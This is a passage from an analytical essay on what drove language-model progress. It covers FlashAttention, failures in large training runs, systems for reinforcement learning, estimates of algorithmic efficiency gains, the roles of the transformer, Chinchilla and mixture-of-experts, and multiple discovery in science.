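2. The second tile has a higher maximum, 2.83. The GPU multiplies the old totals by e^(0.71−2.83) = 0.120, which gives 0.120 and (0.120, 0).
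3. It adds "dog", with weight 1, and "barked", with weight e^(2.12−2.83) = 0.493. The total becomes 1.613 and the weighted sum (1.106, 4.986).
4. Dividing one by the other gives (0.69, 3.09), the same output as before.

FlashAttention gives the same result as ordinary attention, apart from rounding, but never writes the full table of scores to main memory. In the backward pass, it recomputes scores instead of storing them, which takes slightly more arithmetic but less time. Some training setups reportedly ran three times as fast. Others gained less, because the method speeds up only attention. If attention took 30% of the time and became three times as fast, the whole run would take 80% as long.

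### Keeping a run alive

Meta logged 466 interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3's training, 47 of them planned and 419 unplanned. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unplanned interruptions, and GPU memory caused another 72. Since the GPUs work in step, one failure can stop all 16,384. Unplanned interruptions came about every three hours, even though that rate averages out to only one per GPU in almost six years.

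*TrainMover* (2024) cites an earlier figure from Meta of one failure every 7.9 hours for jobs with 1,024 GPUs. At the same rate per chip, a job of Llama 3's size would have failed every half hour. Meta's earlier figure and Llama 3's come from different clusters, so newer hardware may explain much of the difference. To limit the time lost to each failure, Llama 3's engineers saved the model's state often, shortened restarts and wrote tools to locate faults. Only three interruptions needed much manual work. The cluster spent over 90% of the period on useful training, so the average interruption took up less than 17 minutes.

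Some problems slowed the system without appearing as failures. One slow GPU could hold back thousands of others. Throughput also varied by 1% to 2% over the day because the chips slowed down in the midday heat.

OpenAI's staff described similar trouble in a 2025 video about GPT-4.5. *GPT 4.5*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's website, quotes them at length. No single cluster had enough chips, so OpenAI had to train the model across several, which GPT-4's software could not have done without changes. Early in the run, the projected time to completion was two years, but it fell as engineers fixed problems during training.

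One fault crashed the run only once every hundred to a thousand steps. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, an automatic summary of the video, the team voted on possible causes, and the real one received the fewest votes. It was an error in the summation function of PyTorch, a widely used programming library, in code that few other users' programs would run. Fixing it removed several symptoms that had looked unrelated.

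GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people to build, but the methods then became routine. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* reports that five to ten people could probably rebuild GPT-4 now. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o, a model of GPT-4's class, with a much smaller team and many of the methods developed for GPT-4.5. Better software is only part of the reason, as OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam remarked that any task becomes far easier once people know someone has done it.

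### Systems for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning for reasoning shifts much of the work of training from updating the model to generating answers. The model generates one token at a time, and for each new token the GPU has to read the parameters and the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues call generation speed a critical bottleneck for this kind of training.

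DeepSeek designed V3 partly to relieve this bottleneck. The model compresses its stored keys and values to 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for the largest Llama 3 model. A group of 16 answers from R1-Zero's training, each 32,000 tokens long, would need 36 gigabytes with V3's method and 264 with Llama's. V3 also has a small extra module that predicts one token further ahead. The main model checks this prediction while producing the next token, and because 80% to 90% of the predictions are right, V3 generates text 1.8 times as fast.

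To train Llama 3, Meta had the model generate 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and used a reward model to select the best for further training. Meta more than doubled the throughput of this step by adopting PagedAttention, which allocates memory in small pages as answers grow and lets all the answers to one prompt share the prompt's pages.

The network also limits how fast a model can generate text. Zhao and colleagues calculate that V3 could write at most 67 tokens a second on the type of network they use, but about 1,200 on a newer Nvidia system with much faster links. A 10,000-token answer would take two and a half minutes on the first and eight seconds on the second. Nobody has reached these theoretical maximums in practice, but they show how strongly the pace of reinforcement learning depends on hardware.

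Scoring the answers causes further delays, especially when they are code that has to be run. Short answers also finish long before long ones. Labs can keep the GPUs busy by starting on new questions in the meantime, but some of the training data then comes from an outdated version of the model.

A subtler problem is that laboratories often use one program to generate answers quickly and another to train on them. The programs round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. If the difference is 0.01% per token and always in the same direction, the probability of a 10,000-token answer is off by a factor of 2.7. A chatbot's users would never notice this, but reinforcement learning relies on comparing the two programs' probabilities, so rounding differences can be treated as changes in the model. This helps explain why Khatri and colleagues gained so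 much in 2025 from computing the final layer more precisely.

### Why efficiency studies miss this work

Suppose two laboratories train the same kind of model for a month on identical chips, one at 20% utilization and the other at 40%. The second completes twice as many operations and gets a lower loss. Both models lie on the same curve of loss against operations, so a study of algorithmic efficiency would find no difference between the laboratories' methods and would attribute the second's lead to more compute.

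Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out FlashAttention, which saves time and energy without changing the operation count, and the parallel methods that make large runs feasible.

Financial figures can also leave out this work. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for V3 is the cost of renting the GPUs for the final run at $2 per GPU-hour. It excludes the earlier research and experiments, which made that run so cheap.

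Secrecy adds to the problem, since most leading laboratories publish far less about their systems than Meta and DeepSeek have. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* attributes the model to more compute and data "along with architecture and optimization innovations". Only the later video showed how much work had gone into training across several clusters.

### Ceilings and double counting

The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes doubts that this hidden work adds much progress. He writes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that he has never trained a language model, but his main argument relies only on arithmetic. Utilization cannot exceed 100%, so a laboratory at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5 by raising it. A number cannot have fewer than one bit, so reducing precision from 16 bits could gain at most a factor of 16, if speed rose in proportion. Together these allow a factor of 40,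 which gains of fourfold a year would use up in less than three years.

His second argument is that much of the effort only keeps utilization from falling as chips get faster and clusters get larger. The published figures fit this argument. Most of the figures below come from a comment on Byrnes's post. An AI model wrote most of that comment, but its Llama 3 figures match Meta's own. The LLaMA 65B figure comes from *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023).

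| Training run | Year | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 1 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | about 6,000 | 46% |
| LLaMA 65B | 2023 | 2,048 | 49% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | about 12,000 | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | up to 16,384 | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 2,048 | 39–44% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | about 32,000 | 39% |

Byrnes accepts that gains on a fixed set of chips can be large. He guesses a factor of 20 over a careless first version and perhaps 3 over one that engineers have already worked on for months. But he objects to treating these gains as if they could multiply year after year.

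In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that companies regularly find "compute multipliers", many small (about 1.2), some medium (about 2) and a few very large (about 10). His widely quoted guess is that together they now improve efficiency about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this figure counts some progress twice. He gives the example of a laboratory whose utilization falls from 60% to 40% when it buys more chips, then returns to 60% after clever engineering.

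Suppose a laboratory doubles its chips and its engineers keep utilization at 60%, when it would otherwise have fallen to 40%. Its useful compute doubles. Crediting the engineers with a factor of 1.5 and the chips with a factor of 2 would wrongly imply a threefold gain. If the engineers are credited with 1.5, the chips should be credited with only 1.33, which is all they would have added at 40% utilization. The same error can occur when a new chip supports 8-bit arithmetic and engineers adapt the training method to it, if the gain is counted under both hardware and algorithms.

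The passage Byrnes quotes gives some support to his suspicion. Amodei mentions a 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold a year, says it left out efficiency and hardware, and then offers his own figure of four. A natural reading is that his figure includes both. Byrnes also cites an estimate that operations per dollar improve by 30% a year. Removing that improvement from Amodei's figure would leave about 3.1, and multiplying the full four by hardware growth would count the improvement twice.

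But Byrnes also assumes that Amodei must believe in at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years, which the passage supports less well. As commenters pointed out, Amodei was describing the current rate. Over seven years, a fourfold annual gain would compound to about 16,000-fold, but a 1.68-fold annual gain would compound to only 38-fold. Double counting is a real risk, but we can't tell from the quoted passage how much of Amodei's figure it accounts for.

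### Runs that could not otherwise have happened

Flat utilization figures are a poor measure of what the engineering achieved, because they don't show what would have happened without it. Llama 3's batches contained about 2,048 passages of 8,192 tokens. With data parallelism and ZeRO alone, each GPU needs at least one passage, so Meta could have used at most 2,048 GPUs. At the same speed per chip, training would have taken 537 days. With tensor and pipeline parallelism, 16,384 GPUs could finish in 67 days. Meta could have enlarged the batches instead, but beyond a certain size, adding text to each batch does little to improve the model.

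In that comparison, the engineering cut the time by up to a factor of eight, although utilization stayed at about 40%. The factor would be larger for a bigger cluster, so this contribution can keep growing even though utilization has a ceiling. It is not a separate multiplier on the growth in compute, because it helped make that growth possible. Byrnes's rule of recording it under "more compute" therefore keeps the totals right, but the additional compute required engineering as well as money.

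Many of the parts were also predictable responses to known obstacles. A laboratory whose model doesn't fit on one chip will look for ways to divide it, and several groups developed such methods at around the same time. In Mokyr's terms, these are mostly micro-inventions. FlashAttention is harder to classify because it needed a specific insight about memory and appeared only after the transformer had been in use for five years.

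### The hardware lottery

Engineering also affects which ideas researchers can test properly. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is not the best idea. Neural networks benefited in this way. Their central methods were decades old when researchers found that GPUs, built for video games, were very good at the matrix multiplications these methods require.

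The transformer benefited in the same way, since its parallel design suits GPUs. It might have compared less favorably with the LSTM on chips that ran long sequences of small steps efficiently.

DeepSeek's work contains a clear example of an idea dropped because it didn't suit the available hardware. Its engineers devised a logarithmic number format that gave better training accuracy than the standard 8-bit formats in tests on models with about 7 billion parameters. They didn't use it in V3 because current GPUs are slow at computing logarithms and exponentials, so converting the numbers could have added 50% to 100% to the communication work that the format was meant to reduce.

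Chips and networks influence the design of models in smaller ways too. DeepSeek sent each token to experts on at most four servers, because links between servers were about a quarter as fast as those within them. Meta removed one layer from each end of Llama 3's pipeline to even out the work, which left the model with 126 layers. Pipelines also discourage designs in which a layer uses the results of all earlier layers, since those results are on other machines.

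AI methods also influence chip design. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have built-in support for scaling small groups of numbers separately, much as DeepSeek had done in software. Chip makers build for the methods that laboratories already use, which makes those methods cheaper to run and puts unfamiliar ones at a greater disadvantage. A new architecture, for example, has to compete with the transformer on chips that manufacturers have been adapting to transformers for years.

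## How much of the measured gain came from a few large changes

Better systems let a laboratory carry out more operations. Other studies examine how much each operation achieves, and whether the improvement came from a steady series of new methods or from only two or three.

### The eight-month halving time

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the best-known estimate. They collected the losses of about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, measured on Wikipedia text and the Penn Treebank, with each model's size and amount of training text. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which both inputs go further every year:

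L = A/(N·e^(at))^α + B/(D·e^(bt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates at which better methods increase the effect of each parameter and each token of text. Compute is proportional to N times D, so better methods increase the effect of compute at the rate a + b. To use invented figures, if they doubled the effect of each parameter every 24 months and of each token every 12 months, they would double the effect of compute every 8 months.

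In the fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that pace, better methods produced a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Training compute grew about a million-fold in the same years, so better methods supplied 42% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. A second calculation, based on how much each factor lowered the predicted loss, put their share at 5% to 40%.

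The 22,000-fold total comes from extrapolating a trend, and no two models in the data differ in efficiency by nearly that much. Ho and colleagues warned that some recent methods might bring little benefit to small models. They also couldn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better text. They estimated that the transformer brought a 7.2-fold gain (interval 3.3 to 45.7), equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. (Gundlach and colleagues attribute a figure of 60 to this study, but that is an older result for translation systems, which the study quotes.) The formula behind the 7.2 estimate assumes that the transformer lowers loss by the same percentage at every size, so it can capture little of any advantage that grows with scale.

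### Hidden differences between laboratories

The formula also treats every laboratory in a given year as equally skilled. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed how this can distort the result. Suppose laboratories with better methods need less text to build a leading model, and so use less. Models trained on little text will then do surprisingly well, and extra text will seem to help less than it really does. As a result, it will seem to take an enormous amount of extra text to match a year of better methods.

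There is some evidence that Ho and colleagues' fit understates the effect of adding text. Its exponent for text is about 0.04, compared with about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the method stays fixed. If the higher figure is right, a year of better methods is worth a ninth as many doublings of text as the fit implies. The same correction applied to compute would lengthen the halving time from eight months to about six years.

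Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The original study could also have underestimated progress, because laboratories with the best methods may also have the most text. In simulations using the study's dates and amounts of text, a true rate of 45% a year appeared as 93% when skill and amount of text had a correlation of −0.5, and as 16.5% when the correlation was +0.5. The objection is therefore a better reason to widen the uncertainty than to adopt any particular lower figure.

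In a 2026 review, Epoch AI gathered later estimates, most of which include some post-training. Their central figures range from about 3-fold to 20-fold a year, with error bars from 1.1 to 300. Some estimation methods give implausible results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with roughly a fifth of the compute, but a fivefold gain every month would be 244 million-fold a year. A more reliable comparison is between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model that used about the same compute and scored much higher on the MMLU exam. It suggests a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

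The review's best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Its author, who worked on the 2024 study, finds that figure hard to reconcile with the models' designs. Almost six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so 10-fold a year would mean a million-fold gain between two fairly similar designs.

### Taking the gain apart

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain by ablation, removing one component from a working system and measuring how much worse it gets. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

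| Change | Gain on its own |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each step inside a layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Adam, a training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each parameter, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding instead of the 2017 wave-shaped vectors | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside the per-token network | 1.17 |
| Different schedules for lowering the learning rate | under 1.05 |

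None of these gains reaches a factor of 2. Multiplying them together, and by the gain from the LSTM to an early transformer, predicts that a modern transformer should need 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Removing one component at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed.

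The size of this shortfall depends on how the combined gain is measured. Multiplying the separate gains from the four refinements made after 2017 gives 3.55, while the fitted scaling curves give a combined gain of 1.33. Comparing individual training runs, which is how the researchers measured the separate gains, gives a combined gain of 2.7, much closer to 3.55.

Either way, small models show nothing like 22,000. Even with generous allowances from other studies for mixture-of-experts, better text and better tokenizers, the total is about 76. Gundlach and colleagues explain the difference by scale. They extended their fitted curves for LSTMs and transformers to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and calculated Chinchilla's advantage over the 2020 scaling advice at the same budget. The current version of their paper gives these results:

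| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else counted | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, we calculate each change's share from logarithms, which add. The first two changes account for (2.55 + 0.57)/3.53, or 88%, of the total. The remaining factor of 2.6 is about what the four refinements (a combined factor of 1.33) and an assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts would give. Commentaries on earlier versions of the paper quote totals above 20,000, partly because they extend the curves to larger budgets.

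The 88% is a share of the 3,360 that the researchers could reconstruct. Their total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and many small improvements that they didn't test might account for the gap. If so, the two large changes supply 72% of the whole. The shortfall may be larger, because Gundlach and colleagues treat the 22,000 as covering 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues calculated it from 2014. Eleven years at an eight-month halving time would give about 93,000, and the two changes would then supply 63%, still a majority.

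### The same models, improving by 63% a year or by nothing

If a few changes supply most of the gain and their advantage grows with compute, efficiency can seem to improve long after they were invented. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a simple model of this. Researchers usually assume that capability equals A × T, where T is training compute and A is algorithm quality, so they estimate A by dividing capability by compute. In the paper's model, capability is instead T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, so good algorithms help only as far as there is compute to exploit them.

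Suppose A stays at 1,000. When T is 10, capability is 10 × 10, or 100. When T rises to 100, capability is 10,000. Dividing capability by compute gives 10 in the first case and 100 in the second, so anyone using the standard formula would report a tenfold improvement in algorithms even though nobody had invented anything.

The same thing happens with Gundlach and colleagues' mixture-of-experts transformers, which improve by 63% a year against LSTMs but not at all against ordinary transformers. The models all follow one recipe, and only their training compute grows. An advantage of 100 over the LSTM would become 163 after one year and 266 after two, while an advantage of 2 over ordinary transformers would stay at 2. Both growth rates are correct. The 63% rate is relevant to how much worse off the field would be if it had kept the LSTM, and the zero rate to whether this year's recipe is better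 than last year's.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steve Byrnes concludes that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of the method. He accepts that the transformer made a huge difference but thinks everything since 2018, apart from Chinchilla, has improved the core learning algorithm by less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year. The reconstruction is compatible with his view. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at a budget of only 10^16 FLOP the whole gain over the period was perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law (a doubling every two years) would bring in a decade.

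### Long extrapolation and missing data

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* overstates the case for scale dependence by treating it as conclusive. The LSTM experiments stopped near 10^17 FLOP, and the reconstruction extends their curve by a factor of about 100,000. Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity test puts the total gain anywhere from 485 to 35,860, but the share from the transformer and Chinchilla varies much less. If the other factors stay the same, that share is about 85% at the lower figure and 91% at the higher one.

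Chinchilla's share of the gain depends partly on what developers would have done without it. The factor of 3.7 applies to those who would have followed the 2020 advice, but for many models nobody outside the laboratory knows which rule the developers used.

The more serious gap is that Gundlach and colleagues ran no ablations on training text, since loss can't fairly rank two corpora. They cite a comparison in which most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another, and a newer collection whose creators reported a gain of 10, but the 3,360 includes neither. Patel and Han's experiment suggests that the omission matters, because it found a larger gain from six years of better text than from six years of better recipes. Their factor of 12 can't simply go into the table, since they measured benchmark scores and not loss. If it could, the two large changes would supply about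 68%.

Recent history also points to data. Epoch AI notes that capabilities rose during the year before its review without much growth in training compute. Better training data could explain that rise, but an advantage that grows only with compute can't. Few of the other estimates can show whether gains depend on training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress by putting many benchmarks on one scale, had too few suitable models at different compute budgets to test this.

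### Mixture-of-experts as a third large change

The assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts now looks low. Such a model uses only a few of its experts for each token, so it can have many more parameters without needing more computation per token.

Clark and colleagues had earlier concluded that this advantage shrinks as models grow, until ordinary "dense" models do better. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, traced that conclusion to two restrictions in the earlier study. It had trained every model on the same amount of text, which left the larger ones undertrained, and had made every expert as large as the layer it replaced. Krajewski and colleagues dropped both restrictions and trained over 100 models with up to 3.7 billion parameters. By their fitted formula, the best mixture-of-experts model at 10^20 FLOP matches a dense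 model trained with 20 times the compute. Above 10^25 FLOP the factor exceeds 40, though that is far beyond the range of their experiments.

In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues found a smaller gain but tested it at a larger size. They used over 300 training runs at the Chinese company Ant Group to derive a formula that predicted a gain of more than 7 at 10^22 FLOP. They then trained a sparse model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model finished with a slightly lower loss and slightly better benchmark scores, using about a seventh of the compute. It also had nearly three times as many parameters to keep in memory, which the compute comparison doesn't include.

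At a hundredth of the compute, one formula puts the advantage at 20 and the other puts it at 7. The advantage grows with compute in both formulas, so Forethought argues that the reconstruction understates how much progress depends on scale.

Replacing the 2 with 7 raises the total to about 11,800 and lowers the combined share of the transformer and Chinchilla to 77%. Counting mixture-of-experts as a third large change raises the combined share to 97%. These recipes came after 2023, so the lower figure may still be fair for the models the reconstruction covers.

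It is also debatable whether mixture-of-experts is one change. Shazeer and colleagues placed a mixture-of-experts layer between LSTM layers in 2017, and later researchers spent years working out how small the experts should be, how many to use and how to spread tokens evenly among them. Someone who counts these steps separately will see many modest improvements rather than one large idea. This is less of a problem for the transformer's 352, because the early design already had most of the transformer's advantage.

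### nanochat's 600-fold fall in cost

GPT-2 and nanochat are both transformers, so comparing them shows how much training improved apart from the largest change, the switch to the transformer. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy announced that nanochat, his public code for training a small chat model, could produce a model that beat GPT-2 on a combined score from 22 tests for about $73. By his calculation, quoted in Willison (2026), OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2, using 32 of Google's TPU chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. nanochat needed three hours on one machine with eight H100 GPUs. The cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

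Byrnes suggests how the 600 might divide:

| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Engineering for the particular hardware and set-up | 2.5 |
| Better training text | 8 |

Byrnes chose the factors so that they would multiply to 600, and says he did not check them in detail. A count of operations gives some independent support. At 40% utilization, eight H100s perform about 3.5 × 10^19 operations in three hours, roughly a thirtieth of the 10^21 used for GPT-2. His factors for algorithms and text multiply to 40, close to that thirtyfold reduction. The split between the two is still a guess, though nanochat trains on carefully selected educational pages, while GPT-2 trained on pages Reddit users had linked to.

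If the split is roughly right, algorithmic changes in the seven years after the transformer brought a fivefold gain at this small scale, or 26% a year. That fits the reconstruction, in which progress is slow at a fixed, small budget. The split also shows a limit of the 88% figure, since better text may be the largest source of gain once both models are transformers.

### Gains that pretraining loss doesn't register

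The shares above cover only pretraining, so the 3,360 figure excludes RLHF, chain-of-thought and reinforcement learning for reasoning, however useful they were. Davidson and colleagues used published benchmark scores to estimate compute-equivalent gains for methods of this kind.

| Method | Gain in training compute | Tasks | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | over 9 | Several reasoning benchmarks | up to 10 times |
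| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 | School mathematics | 200 times |
| Training the checker on graded steps instead of final answers | about 8 | Mathematics | unchanged |
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 | Facts, arithmetic and dates | unchanged |
| InstructGPT | over 3,900 | Following instructions | unchanged |
| InstructGPT | over 130 | Truthfulness and two summarization tests | unchanged |
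| InstructGPT | none | Many standard language benchmarks | unchanged |

Multiplying the figures for chain-of-thought, the checker and instruction-following into a combined gain of more than 900,000 would be meaningless, because no single task benefited from all three by those amounts. Even on one task the methods overlap, since a checker is less useful to a model that already avoids most mistakes by writing out its steps. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns from combining methods but found too few studies to measure them.

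The largest figure in the table, 3,900, is the product of two gains. Training on demonstrations improved on prompting by more than a 30-fold increase in model size would have, and RLHF improved on that by more than a further 130-fold increase. The direct comparison, in which people preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to the full-size GPT-3, supports only a gain equivalent to increasing model size over 100-fold. Both figures are also biased in the method's favor, because they use the preferences that InstructGPT was trained to satisfy.

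Some gains look large only because the old method was barely improving. Google's Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on scientific papers, took the most common of many answers to each problem. A fitted curve put the gain from this method at 1.2 million on a set of competition problems, while the gain on easier school problems was 6. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausibly high. A poor comparison model can also inflate the gain. The largest PaLM model had too little training text for its size, which made extra compute look less useful and chain-of-thought look better. The gain from chain-of-thought was much smaller with a different family of models.

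Ho and Berg's tenfold estimate for reasoning models has similar problems, and a controlled experiment would be hard to design. Forethought points out that reinforcement learning comes last, and that earlier choices about data, pretraining and intermediate training all affect how well it works. Much of its value may also come from helping models with unfamiliar kinds of task, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that.

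## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table gives the results for each advance. It has no row for larger pretraining runs because they are the baseline for the size and possibility tests.

| Advance | Novelty | Size | Trend | Timing | Possibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Moderate | About 8-fold in small models, probably tens at 2017 budgets | No clear break | Probably one or two years later without it | Yes for parallel training, no for this exact design |
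| Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters | Low | About 3- to 4-fold over the 2020 advice | Not measured | Close to inevitable | No |
| Instruction tuning and RLHF | Low by 2022 | About 100-fold in human preference, none in loss | Break in adoption only | Close to inevitable for instruction tuning, less clear for RLHF | Partly |
| Chain-of-thought | Low | More than 8.7-fold on arithmetic in a large model, little on most other tasks | No clear break | Close to inevitable after GPT-3 | Yes, if the complexity conjecture holds |
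| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Low for the parts, moderate for the result | About tenfold on mathematics and science, very uncertain | Clear break | Close to inevitable by 2024 | Probably, for long problems |
| Systems engineering | Mostly low | Up to 8-fold shorter training for Llama 3 | Utilization roughly flat | Mostly close to inevitable | Yes, since the largest models don't fit on one chip |

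None of the advances scores high on novelty, and only one came with a clear jump in capability. The timing column is the least certain because it is based on near misses and rediscoveries.

### Ideas that waited for larger models

Several of these ideas were years old before they worked well in language models. Ling's team had networks write out their working in 2017, three years before GPT-3's users got good results from it. OpenAI first tried RLHF for language that same year, five years before ChatGPT. AlphaGo learned from wins and losses in 2016, eight years before o1.

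The small size of early models is the usual explanation for the delay, and it fits reasoning training better than RLHF. Epoch AI suggests that both methods would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2. This is convincing for reasoning training, because a model learns nothing from problems it never solves. But contractors preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, which had fewer parameters than GPT-2, to the full-size GPT-3, so the claim is too strong for RLHF. That small model had trained on much more text than GPT-2, so compute helped, but much of the delay probably came from working out what to ask contractors to do.

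The transformer didn't have to wait. It beat the existing translation systems in its first paper, and larger models only increased its advantage.

### Did compute produce the ideas?

If an idea works only in a large model, one explanation is that compute produced it. The opposite explanation is that ideas such as the transformer made compute worth buying. One way to compare the two is to look at how much compute the inventors used.

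Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 methods used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each method, he added up the operations in the experiments of the paper that introduced it. Training all the models in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, a few percent of GPT-2's training compute, on one machine with eight GPUs. Nine of the methods took almost no operations to test, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and so didn't need a full training run. Some still needed many chips. ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among GPUs, required hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

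About half of the methods could have been invented with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, and the same share with no more than eight H100s. Inventing most of them therefore took far less compute than using them in a frontier model.

The amounts of computation are rising, however. Among methods that used a significant number of operations, the total grew 2.5-fold a year, while the computing speed a dollar could buy grew only 1.3-fold. If this growth continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, about three times what it took to train GPT-3. New ideas may not require that much, since researchers with more chips run larger experiments, and Barnett points out that they could probably manage with less.

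A more serious limitation is that the catalogue contains only successful methods. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Suppose 20 ideas look promising in tests of 10^20 FLOP each, and a laboratory then tests all of them at 10^22 FLOP each and finds that two still help. The papers introducing those two would report 2 × 10^20 FLOP between them, but identifying them would have taken 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a thousand times as much. Barnett acknowledges that his totals leave out failed experiments and most later tests at scale.

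Compute therefore helped researchers select ideas more than it helped generate them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly notes that more compute lets researchers run more experiments to validate their ideas. Small tests can also mislead in the other direction, by hiding the advantage of methods that improve with scale.

The supply of compute also affects which ideas people look for. Members of the GPT-4.5 team, quoted in *GPT 4.5*, said that OpenAI was mostly short of compute through GPT-4 and directed its research accordingly. With GPT-4.5 it began to run short of data in some areas, and the team expected the next stage to be accumulating 10% or 20% improvements in how much a model learns from its data.

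New ideas also clearly gave laboratories reasons to buy compute, and at each stage compute bought for one purpose made another idea workable. Without a design that could be trained in parallel, such as the transformer, a laboratory would have had little reason to buy the chips for GPT-3. Users of GPT-3 then found chain-of-thought prompting, which nobody had designed the model for. Laboratories could later train this kind of reasoning with reinforcement learning, and o1's results gave them a reason to spend heavily on doing so.

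### What multiple discovery can show

Several groups arrived at some of these ideas separately, as often happens in science. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, including calculus, oxygen and the Leyden jar, which Kuhn later discussed. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any one inventor.

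In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, proposing that all scientific discoveries are in principle "multiples", made independently by more than one person, and that the ones needing explanation are those made only once (quoted in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*). This is hard to refute because other people stop looking for a discovery once it is widely known, so a single discoverer doesn't show that nobody else would have succeeded.

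Two years later, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) was more careful about inevitability, arguing that it holds only under conditions nobody had properly identified. Historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed, so they can't tell how many people, and of what ability, are needed to make success likely within a given time. If ten groups each have a 10% chance of solving a problem in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%, compared with 19% for two groups.

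This helps explain why the judgment in the table is firmer for chain-of-thought than for RLHF. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could try a new prompt in minutes. RLHF required contractors, a reward model and a reinforcement learning system, so fewer groups could attempt it.

Merton also observed that a discovery can appear in print and go unnoticed until somebody makes it again. Repetition is then useful because it gives the idea more chances to be noticed. Chain-of-thought fits this pattern. Game players were using it in 2020, and Reynolds and McDonell published a very effective prompt in 2021, but it became a standard technique only after the papers of 2022. Without those papers, the field might have gone on ignoring the idea for a while.

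He also allowed for genius, by which he meant someone whose discoveries would otherwise have taken several lesser scientists to make. Losing such a person would delay progress without stopping it. That may be true of small groups in AI, where some people worked on more than one advance. Uszkoreit, for example, worked on both the 2016 attention model and the transformer.

Multiple discovery is weaker evidence about the whole sequence than about any single step. AI researchers read the same papers and move between the same laboratories, so two groups may have the same idea in the same year because both have just read about a third group's result. Chain-of-thought was close to inevitable once GPT-3 existed, but that is no reason to think GPT-3 had to exist by 2020. If each of four advances had an 80% chance of following the previous one within two years, the chance of all four doing so would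 be 41%.

### One jump or many small steps?

In an online forum exchange about AI progress, one participant argued that technology advances in discrete steps. Nobody invented the aeroplane by gradually improving carriages, or the atomic bomb by tinkering with TNT, and the participant put the change from simple, fully connected networks to transformers in the same class. The participant contrasted these steps with evolution, which can turn one organism into another through small genetic changes that each leave a viable creature, and with training, which changes a network's parameters in a similar way.

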